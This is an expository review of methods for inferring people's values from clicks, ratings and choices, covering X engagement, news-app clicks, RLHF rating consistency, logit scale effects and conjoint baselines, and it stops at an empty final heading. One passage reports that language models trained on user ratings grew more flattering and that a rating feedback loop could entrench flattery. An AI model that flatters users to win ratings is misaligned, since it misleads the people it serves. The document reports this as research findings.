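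The negative figures seem to have more to do with the type of engagement than with poor labels. People usually repost what they agree with, but they may reply to argue. Labeling errors are probably not the main reason, because random errors would pull a correlation toward zero, not below it, and the same kind of labels produced clearly positive correlations for likes and reposts. An analyst who inferred Democrats' values from replies would get a ranking slightly opposed to the one Democrats report, but would get a fairly similar one from reposts.

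Epstein and colleagues offer two explanations of the party difference, but their data can't distinguish between them. Democrats may reply more often to posts that offend their values, which would lead the algorithm to show them more such posts. X's code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so even rare replies could have a large effect. Alternatively, X may have more popular posts that express values Republicans hold. Even the posts Republicans reply to would then match their values more often, and the algorithm would learn from overall engagement that already favors those values. The two effects could also reinforce each other.

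The evidence on replies is thin. The 961 engagements with labeled posts came from only 149 participants. If replies made up 6.8 percent of these, the share Epstein and colleagues report for engagement, there were about 65. The study was also observational, so it can't show that replies changed the feed.

According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the system for predicting replies had been the largest source of posts that made people angry. He said X had changed it the month before to favor friends' posts. His account supports the first explanation's claim that angry replies shaped feeds, but it doesn't explain why Democrats' feeds matched their values less. The change also means that the figures describe an older version of the algorithm.

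### News interests and news clicks

A simpler approach is to compare the topics people say they want to read about with the topics they open. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, did this with six months of clicks from a mobile news app, whose users had selected their favorite categories. For 77.2 percent of 698 users, the category they clicked most was one they had selected.

Much of this agreement would have occurred even without people's own selections. When Park gave each user another user's selections at random, the match rate was still 61.5 percent. Random sets of the same size, weighted toward popular categories, matched 54.8 percent of the time. One category received 69 percent of all clicks, so anyone who had selected it was likely to match. People's own selections were informative, but they matched only 15.7 percentage points more often than another user's.

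Park also compared each user's selections with their three most-clicked categories, using

overlap = categories in both sets / categories in either set

The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for another user's selections and 0.14 for random sets. The average is low partly because the measure understates agreement. Someone who selects eight categories and reads mostly three of them gets 3/8, or 0.38, even though everything they read most is on their list. If they clicked only one article, they could score at most 1/8. Among users with at least five clicks, the average rose to 0.30.

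The clicks also depended on where people found the articles. About 65 percent came from headline sections, and these clicks matched users' recorded interests less closely than clicks in category sections. That could mean people follow their interests when they browse deliberately and follow the day's big stories otherwise. The difference could also arise partly because someone who opens the sports section has already chosen the topic before choosing an article. Interest in a category may also have little to do with a person's values.

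### Different tasks, different answers

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 US social media users aged 19 to 24. The study measured engagement in a mock feed, where participants had one minute to react to eight posts, with a visible timer and instructions to act instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

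Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those posts significantly more. This result can't show how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues screened out four people who didn't have one. To qualify, a participant had to engage with a low-quality post and then give that type of content no more than one coin. The two tasks also differed in how hurried people were, which posts they saw and what they were asked, so the gap may not be a conflict between what people do and what they value. A person can react to a conspiracy theory because it is ridiculous and still want none in their feed. One participant described liking such a post once and then being shown many more.

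The study's more useful evidence comes from interviews in which participants arranged a feed of posts for an imaginary user and explained their choices. They put trustworthy sources near the top, but they also considered the user's interests and what the user's friends had shared. Even with time to think, they didn't rank posts by quality alone, so a weight on quality inferred from their deliberate choices would still leave out much of what guided them.

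The wording of a question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users in 18 countries about videos they had just been shown. Users' answers on whether a video made them likely to return for similar posts correlated 0.63 with their answers on whether it was worth their time, and 0.58 with their answers on whether it matched their interests. Their stated likelihood of returning was also a better predictor of next-day return than their engagement was. So what people say can help predict their behavior, at least when the question is about that behavior.

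People may also give different answers about what they want and what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on each. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was better spent with those based on their ideal preferences. An analyst who asks only "Do you want to see this?" might find that the answers agree with clicks, and would miss that both conflict with people's ideals.

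### Letting people set the weights

A platform could let people choose weights instead of inferring them. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave 47 US users of X a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values. Raising a slider moved posts expressing that value up the user's own feed, and lowering it moved them down. Because people chose these settings deliberately, the settings are much closer to stated preferences than clicks are.

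For each person, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues correlated the slider settings with the person's answers to a values questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.39 and were positive for 94 percent of participants. They were statistically significant for only 38 percent, which is unsurprising because each was calculated from just 19 values.

This is the best agreement between behavior and Schwartz's values in any of these studies, apart from Democrats' reposts, but the design made agreement more likely. Participants completed the questionnaire just before they used the sliders, so some may have tried to be consistent. The sliders also named and explained the values. And if nearly everyone rates caring above power on both measures, each person's settings will correlate with their own answers even if they fit a stranger's just as well. Swapping questionnaires between participants, as Park did with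 news interests, would show how much of the 0.39 is specific to each person.

A correlation of 0.39 is also consistent with many people wanting a feed that differs from their values. Someone who cares about the natural world may go to X for jokes and turn down the slider for that value. The sliders also may not always have done what people expected. They produced an order almost unrelated to X's own (a rank correlation of 0.06), yet participants who had moved more than one slider could pick out their own version of the feed only 61.5 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

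In a separate experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked feeds by one value at a time, choosing values that the participant had rated highly. Participants recognized the right feed in 76 percent of trials. Of the 19 values, the one closest to civility had the lowest recognition rate. Schwartz calls it interpersonal conformity, and participants saw it labeled "Respect". Only 47 percent of the 17 people who rated it highly picked the feed meant to contain more of it. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 71 percent, but what the software labeled as respect may not have been what these people meant by it.

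## Are inferred weights stable across time and situations?

Suppose the analyst repeats the March estimate in September and finds that Eastfield's civility weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. Members may care less about civility than they did, but the drop could also be sampling noise. If each estimate comes from 100 pairs of posts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.29, so noise could easily produce a drop of 0.3. With 1,000 pairs per estimate, the standard error is about 0.09, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

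The situation may also have changed, such as when a town starts arguing about a school closure. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM raters penalized AI answers for refusals and disclaimers by about 2 points on average, but by 1.2 points less in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Someone who started asking about politics would therefore seem to have become more tolerant of refusals, even if their values had not changed.

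An analyst can separate these explanations only if the same people respond to the same items more than once. Noise makes answers differ even when the repeats are minutes apart. The effect of a situation should disappear when the original situation returns, while a lasting change in the person should remain. Feeds rarely repeat items, so the best evidence comes from surveys and experiments.

### Making the same choice again

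In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. In their second study, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On three easy choices, participants picked the patient they usually chose at least 99 percent of the time. On three choices that divided the participants, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time.

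Someone who chose by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent over 20 showings, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance. Most participants therefore had a preference in the hard cases, even though they didn't always follow it.

A different choice doesn't necessarily mean a weight has changed. In the logit model, a member whose civility weight stays at 0.7 opens the civil post in 67 percent of pairs that differ only in tone. If the forum showed the same pair twice, and mood and other unrecorded influences varied in between, the member would choose differently the second time in 44 percent of cases.

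Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for changes in the weights themselves. They analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney-allocation choices between patients who differed on eight attributes. Participants changed their answers to repeated choices 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12).

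Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so the models would have disagreed somewhat even if nobody had changed. But noise alone would produce as much disagreement after one day as after ten. The decline therefore suggests a small real change, although practice could have caused it, since participants had made more choices by the later sessions.

Some participants relied more and more on the attribute that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what they thought. An analyst would want to ignore the change in the first case and update the weights in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

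### Answers without an opinion behind them

Unstable answers can also come from people who have no opinion. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, analyzed interviews with Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers at different times correlated only weakly. The correlations over four years were about as high as those over two, though they should have been lower if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that some people held firm opinions on such an issue while the rest answered more or less at random, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

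The flat correlations could also arise if everyone had a stable opinion but the question was vague, because answers would then vary as much over two years as over four. The kidney choices allow a rough check on Converse's idea. If about a third of Boerstler and colleagues' participants had guessed on the hard choices and the rest had never wavered, average stability would still have been about 87 percent, but the standard deviation between people would have been about 19 points. The actual standard deviation was about 14 points, which fits better with preferences of varying strength.

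Another possibility is that people often have no complete ranking of the options, so they construct a preference when someone asks, using whichever considerations come to mind (Slovic, 1995). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues summarize the evidence for this view in *Position* (2026). For example, people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher rating. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". In *PRISM-X*, a study of AI models by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on a favorite only 69 percent of the time.

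A constructed preference can still reflect a lasting value. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one person dismissed a patient's future working hours as irrelevant to who should get a kidney, but while comparing two patients began to treat them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The concern for quality of life may well be lasting, but the weight this person gave working hours changed when they seemed relevant to it.

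### Testing whether ratings reflect preferences

Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether these judgments are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type | Where the response comes from | Information about values | Suggested treatment |
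|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot | Weak | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, or the task is faulty | None | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Strongest | Use it for training |

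Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A person should rate an item similarly when it is repeated later, reworded, or presented in a different order, and should take a coherent position across items about the same value. They treat failure of the first test mainly as a sign of non-attitudes and failure of the second as a sign of constructed preferences. None of the tests can detect people who consistently interpret a word like "helpful" differently from others.

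Neither dataset they studied was designed for these tests. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated identical answers from the same model to the same message at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

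The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. In 17 percent of comparisons, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded one.

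Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that, with five raters per verdict, filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority's harmful-or-not verdict for 18.6 percent of requests.

### Does inconsistency mean that a preference is missing?

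That last result depends on how they measured inconsistency, which had nothing to do with repeated questions. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random requests, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives every privacy request 30 and every weapons request 90 has a ratio of 0. Another rater, who gives 10 to the harmless requests and 90 to the dangerous ones in both themes, has a ratio of about 1. The filter would remove the second rater, who has judged the requests more carefully and might give the same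 ratings a year later.

The size of the effect is also unclear. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 requests when only the consistent raters were counted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent ones were. These add up to 28, or 18.7 percent of the requests. If the headline figure is this sum, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped only 17 verdicts, or about 11 percent. Some flips are unsurprising, because Li and colleagues aimed for nearly two-thirds of the requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale. Any split between strict and lenient raters would probably flip some of those. If the lenient raters sincerely thought the requests were less harmful, the filter removed their values rather than noise.

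The PRISM results have different problems. Ghafouri and colleagues started with 136 pairs of conflicting ratings, but in 70 of them the same message had received different answers, which people can reasonably rate differently. The 44 cases are much stronger evidence because the answers were identical. But PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at every turn after the first, so some of the identical answers may have appeared side by side. Participants might then have felt obliged to prefer one. Ratings may also depend on the alternatives, so a greeting could get 100 next to a bad answer and 50 next to a better one.

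The classification is inconclusive because it depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine a preference about the content. They could imagine none about greetings and similar exchanges, and classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. They also acknowledge that they can't determine how common non-attitudes are from these results, because they examined only conflicting ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone can answer inconsistently and still have a preference. They describe a person who chooses one answer over another in 75 percent of contexts as having a weak preference that developers can defensibly use for training. Their evidence shows that some ratings reveal little about values and that wording can matter a lot, but it doesn't show that most inconsistent raters lack preferences.

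They sensibly suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items for each rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A forum could do much the same by showing members a few pairs of headlines again.

### Stable differences that are hard to find

Even if the weights of a group's members differ in stable ways, an analyst may be unable to tell which members have which weights. Chen and colleagues found this problem in PRISM. For each of 12 text features, they estimated how much the weight varied between people and how much between one person's conversations.

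Stable differences between people were largest for length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these differences follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 gives longer answers lower ratings, other things being equal. The weight varied about as much between conversations as between people, again with a standard deviation of 0.17.

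The evidence for stable differences in length is strong if the model is right. Chen and colleagues' test statistic was 103, while in 100 simulated datasets without stable differences it never exceeded 5.7. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result. "Stable" here means stable across the conversations in one study, not across months or years.

Chen and colleagues then randomly divided each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. Across the 12 features, the average correlation between the halves was about 0.02. Each half contained only about three conversations, so this low correlation is not proof that the weights are unstable. In simulated data with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was only 0.044. Based on that figure, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that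 a reliability of 0.8 would require about 260 conversations per person.

People's reported reasons for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. Consistency alone doesn't make them better measures of what influenced the choices, since people may give the same explanation each time.

### A precise average of unreliable scores

An analyst who wants to describe a group doesn't need to know each member's weight. Suppose that stable differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, as in PRISM, and that the individual estimates, which also contain noise, have a total standard deviation of 0.8. Then

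reliability of one person's estimate = 0.17² / 0.8² = 0.045

standard error of the mean of 400 people = 0.8 / √400 = 0.04

Only about 4.5 percent of the variation in individual estimates reflects stable differences between people. Suppose one person's estimate is 1.03, which is 0.8 above the average of 0.23. The best guess for that person's true weight is 0.23 + 0.045 × 0.8, or about 0.27, so telling them that they care unusually strongly about length would be a mistake. The noise mostly cancels in the group's average, which has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.31.

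Averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If a taste for good grammar adds 0.2 to every Eastfield member's civility weight, the average will be 0.2 too high whether there are 400 members or 40,000, even though the standard error with 40,000 is only 0.004. PluriHarms contains a real example of a shared effect. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 91 people's ratings of both reactor requests, and the average was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. If the two requests are equivalent, adding raters would only make the estimate of the wording's effect more precise.

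A group's average weight can also change even if no member's weight changes. Suppose 100 of Eastfield's 400 members have a civility weight of 1.3 and the other 300 have a weight of 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the 100 get tired of the insults and leave, the average drops to 0.5. An analyst who wants to know whether people have changed has to follow the same people over time.

### The PRISM participants two years later

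In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 of the 1,500 people who had joined PRISM in late 2023. The share who used language models daily had grown from 5 to 32 percent. Each participant was shown the description of ideal AI behavior they had written in 2023, and 92 percent agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to revise it, 47 percent made changes, most of them small. Of 20 kinds of preference in the descriptions, only the desire for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 percent of participants.

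This is evidence that stated preferences are stable, but Kirk and colleagues didn't re-estimate the weights behind people's ratings. Agreeing with one's own earlier words is easier than writing the same thing again from scratch, and many people would accept a description such as "honest and unbiased" at any time. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't take part in the follow-up.

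The study also contains indirect evidence that the 2023 ratings still held a little useful information about individuals. Kirk and colleagues had trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also adapted to each individual's ratings. When participants compared single answers from four models, they chose the individually adapted model 31.8 percent of the time and the pooled one 28.5 percent. After full conversations, they rated the adapted model 1.5 points higher out of 100, a small but statistically significant difference. Unreliable individual estimates would have made the advantage small even if nobody's preferences had changed, so its size doesn't show that they had.

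### When a system changes the preferences it measures

A feed that learns from its users also determines what they see next, so it could gradually change the preferences it is meant to measure. Kirk and colleagues' results show how such a loop might start. Models trained on the ratings gave longer answers, flattered users more and acted more like friends, and participants rated answers with these traits higher. If people get used to flattery, they may rate it even higher in the next round, and developers would take those ratings as confirmation that users had always wanted flattery.

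Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, since participants spent less than an hour with the models on average. The desire for personalized guidance grew while people were using AI more, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether AI use caused the increase.

Agan and colleagues' experiment, in which a biased algorithm ordered the films, is firmer evidence for the narrower claim that the order changed what people chose. But people may simply have picked from the top of the list, and the effect could have vanished as soon as the order became random again.

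To find out whether a feed changes preferences, Eastfield could randomly assign half its members to a feed with more civil posts for three months. It would then show all members the same posts in the same random order and estimate each group's civility weight. A higher weight in the group that had seen more civil posts would mean that the feed had changed how members respond to civility, not just which posts they could open. Because a habit that fades in a few weeks isn't a change in values, the forum would need to repeat the test some months after restoring the normal feed.

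## Can groups with the same values get different weights?

Suppose the members of Eastfield and Millbrook care equally about civil tone and equally about local relevance, and their values never change. An analyst could still get different weights for the two forums if choices were more random in one, the feeds showed different posts, or the comparison depended on an arbitrary baseline.

### When one group's choices are more random

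A logit model estimates the product of each weight and a scale parameter, which shrinks as unrecorded influences affect people's choices more. In the table, both forums have true weights of 1.0 for civil tone and 0.5 for local relevance, but Millbrook's scale parameter is half of Eastfield's.

| | Eastfield | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Scale parameter | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimated weight for civil tone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
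| Estimated weight for local relevance | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share choosing a civil post over a plain one | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Civility weight divided by local weight | 2 | 2 |

Millbrook seems to care half as much about both attributes. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned market researchers about this mistake, which was common in comparisons of logit weights from different sources. Analysts can ignore scale as long as they don't compare the size of weights across groups, according to *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*.

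Millbrook's scale parameter could be low even if its members aren't careless. They may read on their phones while waiting for a bus, or unrecorded photos may be shrinking the weights, as in the earlier example.

Disagreement within a group can also look like randomness. Suppose that half of Millbrook's members have a civility weight of 2.0 and the other half have a weight of 0. Their average is 1.0, the same as Eastfield's. The two halves choose a civil post over a plain one 88.1 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, or 69 percent overall, which gives a pooled weight of only 0.80. If everyone's local weight is 0.5, civility also seems to count 1.6 times as much as local relevance instead of twice as much. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) raises a similar concern about studies that treat a group as one typical person, where apparent difficulty in comparing options may come from people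 wanting different things.

Even a pure scale difference could mean either that Millbrook's choices are more random or that its members care less about the recorded attributes. If Millbrook's true weights were 0.5 and 0.25 and its scale parameter were 1, its members would make exactly the same choices as in the table. An analyst can infer from choices only how much the recorded attributes matter compared with everything unrecorded. Attributing Millbrook's smaller weights to randomness is therefore an assumption, though often a reasonable one.

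### Testing whether scale explains the difference

Swait and Louviere proposed a test that works with ordinary logit software. Each step compares two models by their log-likelihoods, where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded choices. The test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of the freer model − log-likelihood of the restricted model)

1. The analyst fits a separate model to each forum, then fits one model to both, with the same weights but a free scale factor for Millbrook. The software tries many scale factors and keeps the best. If the separate models fit significantly better, the weights differ by more than scale, and the test ends.
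2. If they don't, the analyst sets the scale factor to 1 and fits the joint model again. If the fit becomes significantly worse, the forums differ in scale.

Suppose each forum supplies 1,000 choices between a civil post and a plain one and 1,000 between a local post and a plain one, and members choose exactly as often as the table implies. The statistic is 0 in step one, because a scale factor of 0.5 accounts for the whole difference between the forums, and about 35 in step two. With two attributes, values above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5 percent of the time in either step, so the analyst would correctly conclude that the forums differ only in scale.

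The analyst's original estimates were 0.7 for civility and 0.2 for local relevance in Eastfield, and 0.4 and 0.5 in Millbrook. A change in scale moves all weights up or down together. It may account for part of the difference in civility weights, but it can't explain why Millbrook's civility weight is lower and its local relevance weight is higher. With the same number of choices, the statistic in step one would be about 20.

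*Taste or Scale?* (2026), a simulation study in the journal *Medical Decision Making*, applies the test to 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers. Each made three choices among two cancer treatments and no treatment. The treatments differed in months of life gained, survival rate, side effects and cost. The simulation gave both groups the same weights but different scale parameters, and the test correctly identified this pattern. The test statistic was 7.87 for a difference in weights, which wasn't significant, and 134 for a difference in scale. The study illustrates the method well but contains no evidence about real patients or caregivers.

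A failure to find different weights is weak evidence that they are equal. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people with different weights. One group cared about all four attributes of the options, while the other cared about only two and chose more randomly. When Davis and colleagues let the scale differ between the groups, the test did not detect the difference in weights (p = 0.9995).

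The second group's estimated weight for an attribute it ignored was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the first group. The estimated scale factor was 0.32, so a group that valued the attribute as much as the first group but chose more erratically would have a weight of about 0.04 (0.12 × 0.32). In such noisy data, a group that ignores an attribute looks almost the same as one that cares about it but chooses erratically.

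Davis and colleagues analyzed real data from 318 people who chose among plans to offset harm to marine wildlife, and identified 68 who seemed to have chosen at random. When the scale factor was allowed to differ between groups, the test still didn't reject the hypothesis that these 68 had the same weights as everyone else (p = 0.08). Their estimated scale factor was about 0.00000002, and any group can appear to share another group's values if its scale factor is close enough to zero.

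Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the scale factor and each group's rescaled weights. In their simulated example, this would have shown that the second group's weights on two attributes were indistinguishable from zero. For the forums, an interval for the difference in relative weights is more informative than a test result alone, because a wide interval shows that the data are too imprecise to tell whether the relative weights differ.

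### Why richer models don't isolate scale

Some researchers have tried to estimate differences in scale between individuals as well as groups. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model that lets people differ both in their weights and in how randomly they choose. Many later papers used this model to separate the two kinds of difference.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that mixed logit models can't separate differences in scale from other sources of correlation between weights. If people differ in scale, all of a person's weights will be large or small together, so the weights will be correlated across people. But weights can also be correlated for other reasons. In Hess and Train's example, some buyers of efficient appliances respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, which raises the correlation between those two weights.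 Others dislike borrowing and therefore prefer rebates, which lowers it. If the overall correlation is 0.3, no analysis of the choices can determine how much of it comes from scale.

With five attributes, there are ten correlations between pairs of weights. The usual version of the generalized model replaces all ten with a single parameter, which its users call the scale parameter. It reflects whatever correlation a single number can capture, so a significant estimate doesn't show that people differ in scale. Some papers also use the model to find out which demographic groups choose more randomly. Hess and Train object that the estimated effect of age on scale, for example, includes any other age-related variation in weights.

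They recommend a mixed logit that allows correlations among all the coefficients, for analysts who want to allow for scale without claiming to have isolated it. This model would give the forum analyst a better description of how members differ, but it wouldn't show whether Millbrook's members care less or just choose more randomly.

### Comparing ratios instead of weights

Dividing one weight by another removes the scale parameter:

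(scale × civility weight) / (scale × local weight) = civility weight / local weight

The ratio is 2 in both forums in the table, which correctly implies that their members have the same priorities. Ratios also suit Schwartz's theory, in which the relative importance of values guides action, but they can't show that one group cares more about everything.

Economists often divide the weight on an attribute by the weight on cost, which gives the amount people would pay for an improvement in that attribute. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that a pure scale difference cancels from all these ratios, but a difference in sensitivity to cost changes all of them. If richer travelers mind a high fare less, they will pay more to save ten minutes even if they dislike a long journey as much as poorer travelers do.

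The forum analyst could make the same mistake with local relevance. For example, civil tone might have a weight of 1.0 and a photo 0.5 in both forums, while local relevance has a weight of 0.5 in Eastfield and 1.0 in Millbrook. If the analyst divides by the weight for local relevance, civil tone and photos both seem to matter half as much in Millbrook as in Eastfield, but dividing by the weight for civil tone leaves only local relevance different. The second description is simpler, but the first could be true if Millbrook's members care half as much about tone and photos and also choose less randomly. Reporting ratios with several denominators at least shows how much the conclusion depends on which denominator is used.

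Ratios can also be very imprecise. Eastfield's original weights of 0.7 and 0.2 have a ratio of 3.5, but with 1,000 choices of each kind, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 9. In *Taste or Scale?*, caregivers seemed willing to pay $8,047 more than patients for each extra month of life (p = 0.054), although the true difference was zero.

### Adding choices from a survey

An analyst can also combine clicks with survey choices between invented posts, and fit one model to both with shared weights and a separate scale factor for the clicks.

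Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada developed a method that combines actual and hypothetical choices to model travel between cities. They point out that data on actual trips share some weaknesses with clicks, such as uncertainty about which options people considered, and contain no information about services that don't exist yet. Hypothetical choices help with both problems, while actual choices keep the model tied to what people do.

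The method depends on the same weights guiding actual and hypothetical choices. In *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit*, Hensher and Louviere estimated weights from both kinds of choice by commuters in six Australian cities. If the two sets of weights differed only in scale, the last column of this table would contain roughly the same number in every row.

| Attribute | Hypothetical choices | Actual choices | Actual divided by hypothetical |
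|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.548 | −0.470 | 0.86 |
| Time on public transport | −0.075 | −0.010 | 0.13 |
| Time getting to and from it | −0.029 | −0.059 | 2.0 |

Sampling error is too small to explain the spread. A joint model can still force the weights to be equal. When Hensher and Louviere did this in one version of the model, the hypothetical choices received scale factors between 0.40 and 0.56, relative to 1 for actual choices. But those factors partly reflect real differences between the weights. The first step of Swait and Louviere's test can detect such differences, so an analyst should run it before combining the data.

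If both forums' members have similar survey weights but Millbrook's click weights are all smaller, the cause is more likely Millbrook's app or feed than its members' values. The survey weights could also differ in scale, for instance if more of Millbrook's members answer in a second language.

### Differences that depend on the baseline

In conjoint experiments, survey respondents choose between profiles with randomized attributes. Political scientists use these experiments to study preferences about candidates and policies. They usually report how much each level of an attribute changes the chance that people choose a profile, compared with a reference level that the researcher picks.

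*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows with data from published articles that comparing these effects between groups can produce differences of "arbitrary sign, size, and significance". Suppose the forums run an experiment in which posts are equally often rude, neutral or warm. The table shows how often members choose posts with each tone.

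| Tone | Eastfield | Millbrook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| Neutral | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| Warm | 60% | 65% | −5 points |

The same choices by members can make either group seem to like warmth more, depending on which posts are the reference. With rude posts as the reference, warmth adds 30 points in Eastfield and 25 in Millbrook, so Eastfield seems to like it more. With neutral posts as the reference, warmth adds nothing in Eastfield and 20 points in Millbrook, so Millbrook seems to.

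The sign changes because

difference in effects = difference at the chosen level − difference at the reference level

For warm posts, this is −5 − (−10) = +5 points with rude posts as the reference, and −5 − 15 = −20 points with neutral ones. Both figures correctly describe how much a change in tone affects each group, but neither measures how much each group likes warm posts.

Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing marginal means, which are the percentages in the table. A marginal mean is the average response to all profiles with a given level, so it doesn't depend on a reference level. By this measure, warm posts do slightly better in Millbrook. Leeper and colleagues also recommend an omnibus F-test, which checks whether letting effects differ between groups improves the model as a whole. Its result doesn't depend on the reference level either, but it doesn't identify which levels differ.

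Marginal means don't remove differences in scale. In a group that chooses more randomly, every marginal mean moves toward 50%. If people rate posts instead of choosing between them, a group that rates generously will have higher marginal means for every level.

The results also depend on the mix of profiles. *Why Conjoint Results Depend on Profile Distribution* summarizes a 2022 paper by Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai, who point out that most experiments show every profile equally often, however common it is in the world. Suppose the logit weights are 0 for rude, 0.5 for neutral and 1.0 for warm posts. If the competing posts are split equally among the three tones, people choose warm posts 62 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the competing posts are rude and the rest are split equally between neutral and warm, people choose warm posts 70 percent of the time. Both forums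 should therefore see the same mix, even though a mix that is realistic for Eastfield may not be for Millbrook.

### Different feeds, different clicks

Outside an experiment, the platform determines the mix of posts each group sees. Suppose members of both forums click on 20 percent of the civil posts they see and 10 percent of the others, but civil posts make up 60 percent of Eastfield's feed and 30 percent of Millbrook's.

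| For every 100 posts shown | Eastfield | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Civil posts | 60 | 30 |
| Clicks on civil posts | 12 | 6 |
| Clicks on other posts | 4 | 7 |
| Civil posts' share of clicks | 75% | 46% |

Anyone who looked only at the clicks would think that Eastfield's members like civil posts much more. The difference between Democrats and Republicans on X could have a similar cause.

A choice model doesn't solve the problem if the analyst gets the options wrong. Suppose half the posts in each forum's archive are civil, and the analyst assumes members chose from the whole archive. Eastfield's members clicked on civil posts three times as often as on others, which gives a weight of ln(3), or 1.10. Millbrook's weight is ln(6/7), or −0.15, so its members seem to dislike civility slightly.

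The remedy is to condition on exposure by comparing clicks only with the posts that members saw. In both forums, civil posts are then twice as likely as others to get a click, and both weights are ln(2), or 0.69. This requires the platform to supply a record of every post it displayed, including those members ignored, but many public datasets contain only the responses.

Even a complete display record may not show what people saw. If Millbrook's members never scroll down to half of the civil posts their app loads, they will click on only 10 percent of the loaded civil posts. That is the same rate as for other posts, so their civility weight will be zero. The analyst therefore also needs each post's position and, ideally, how long it was on screen.

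### Correcting for who sees what

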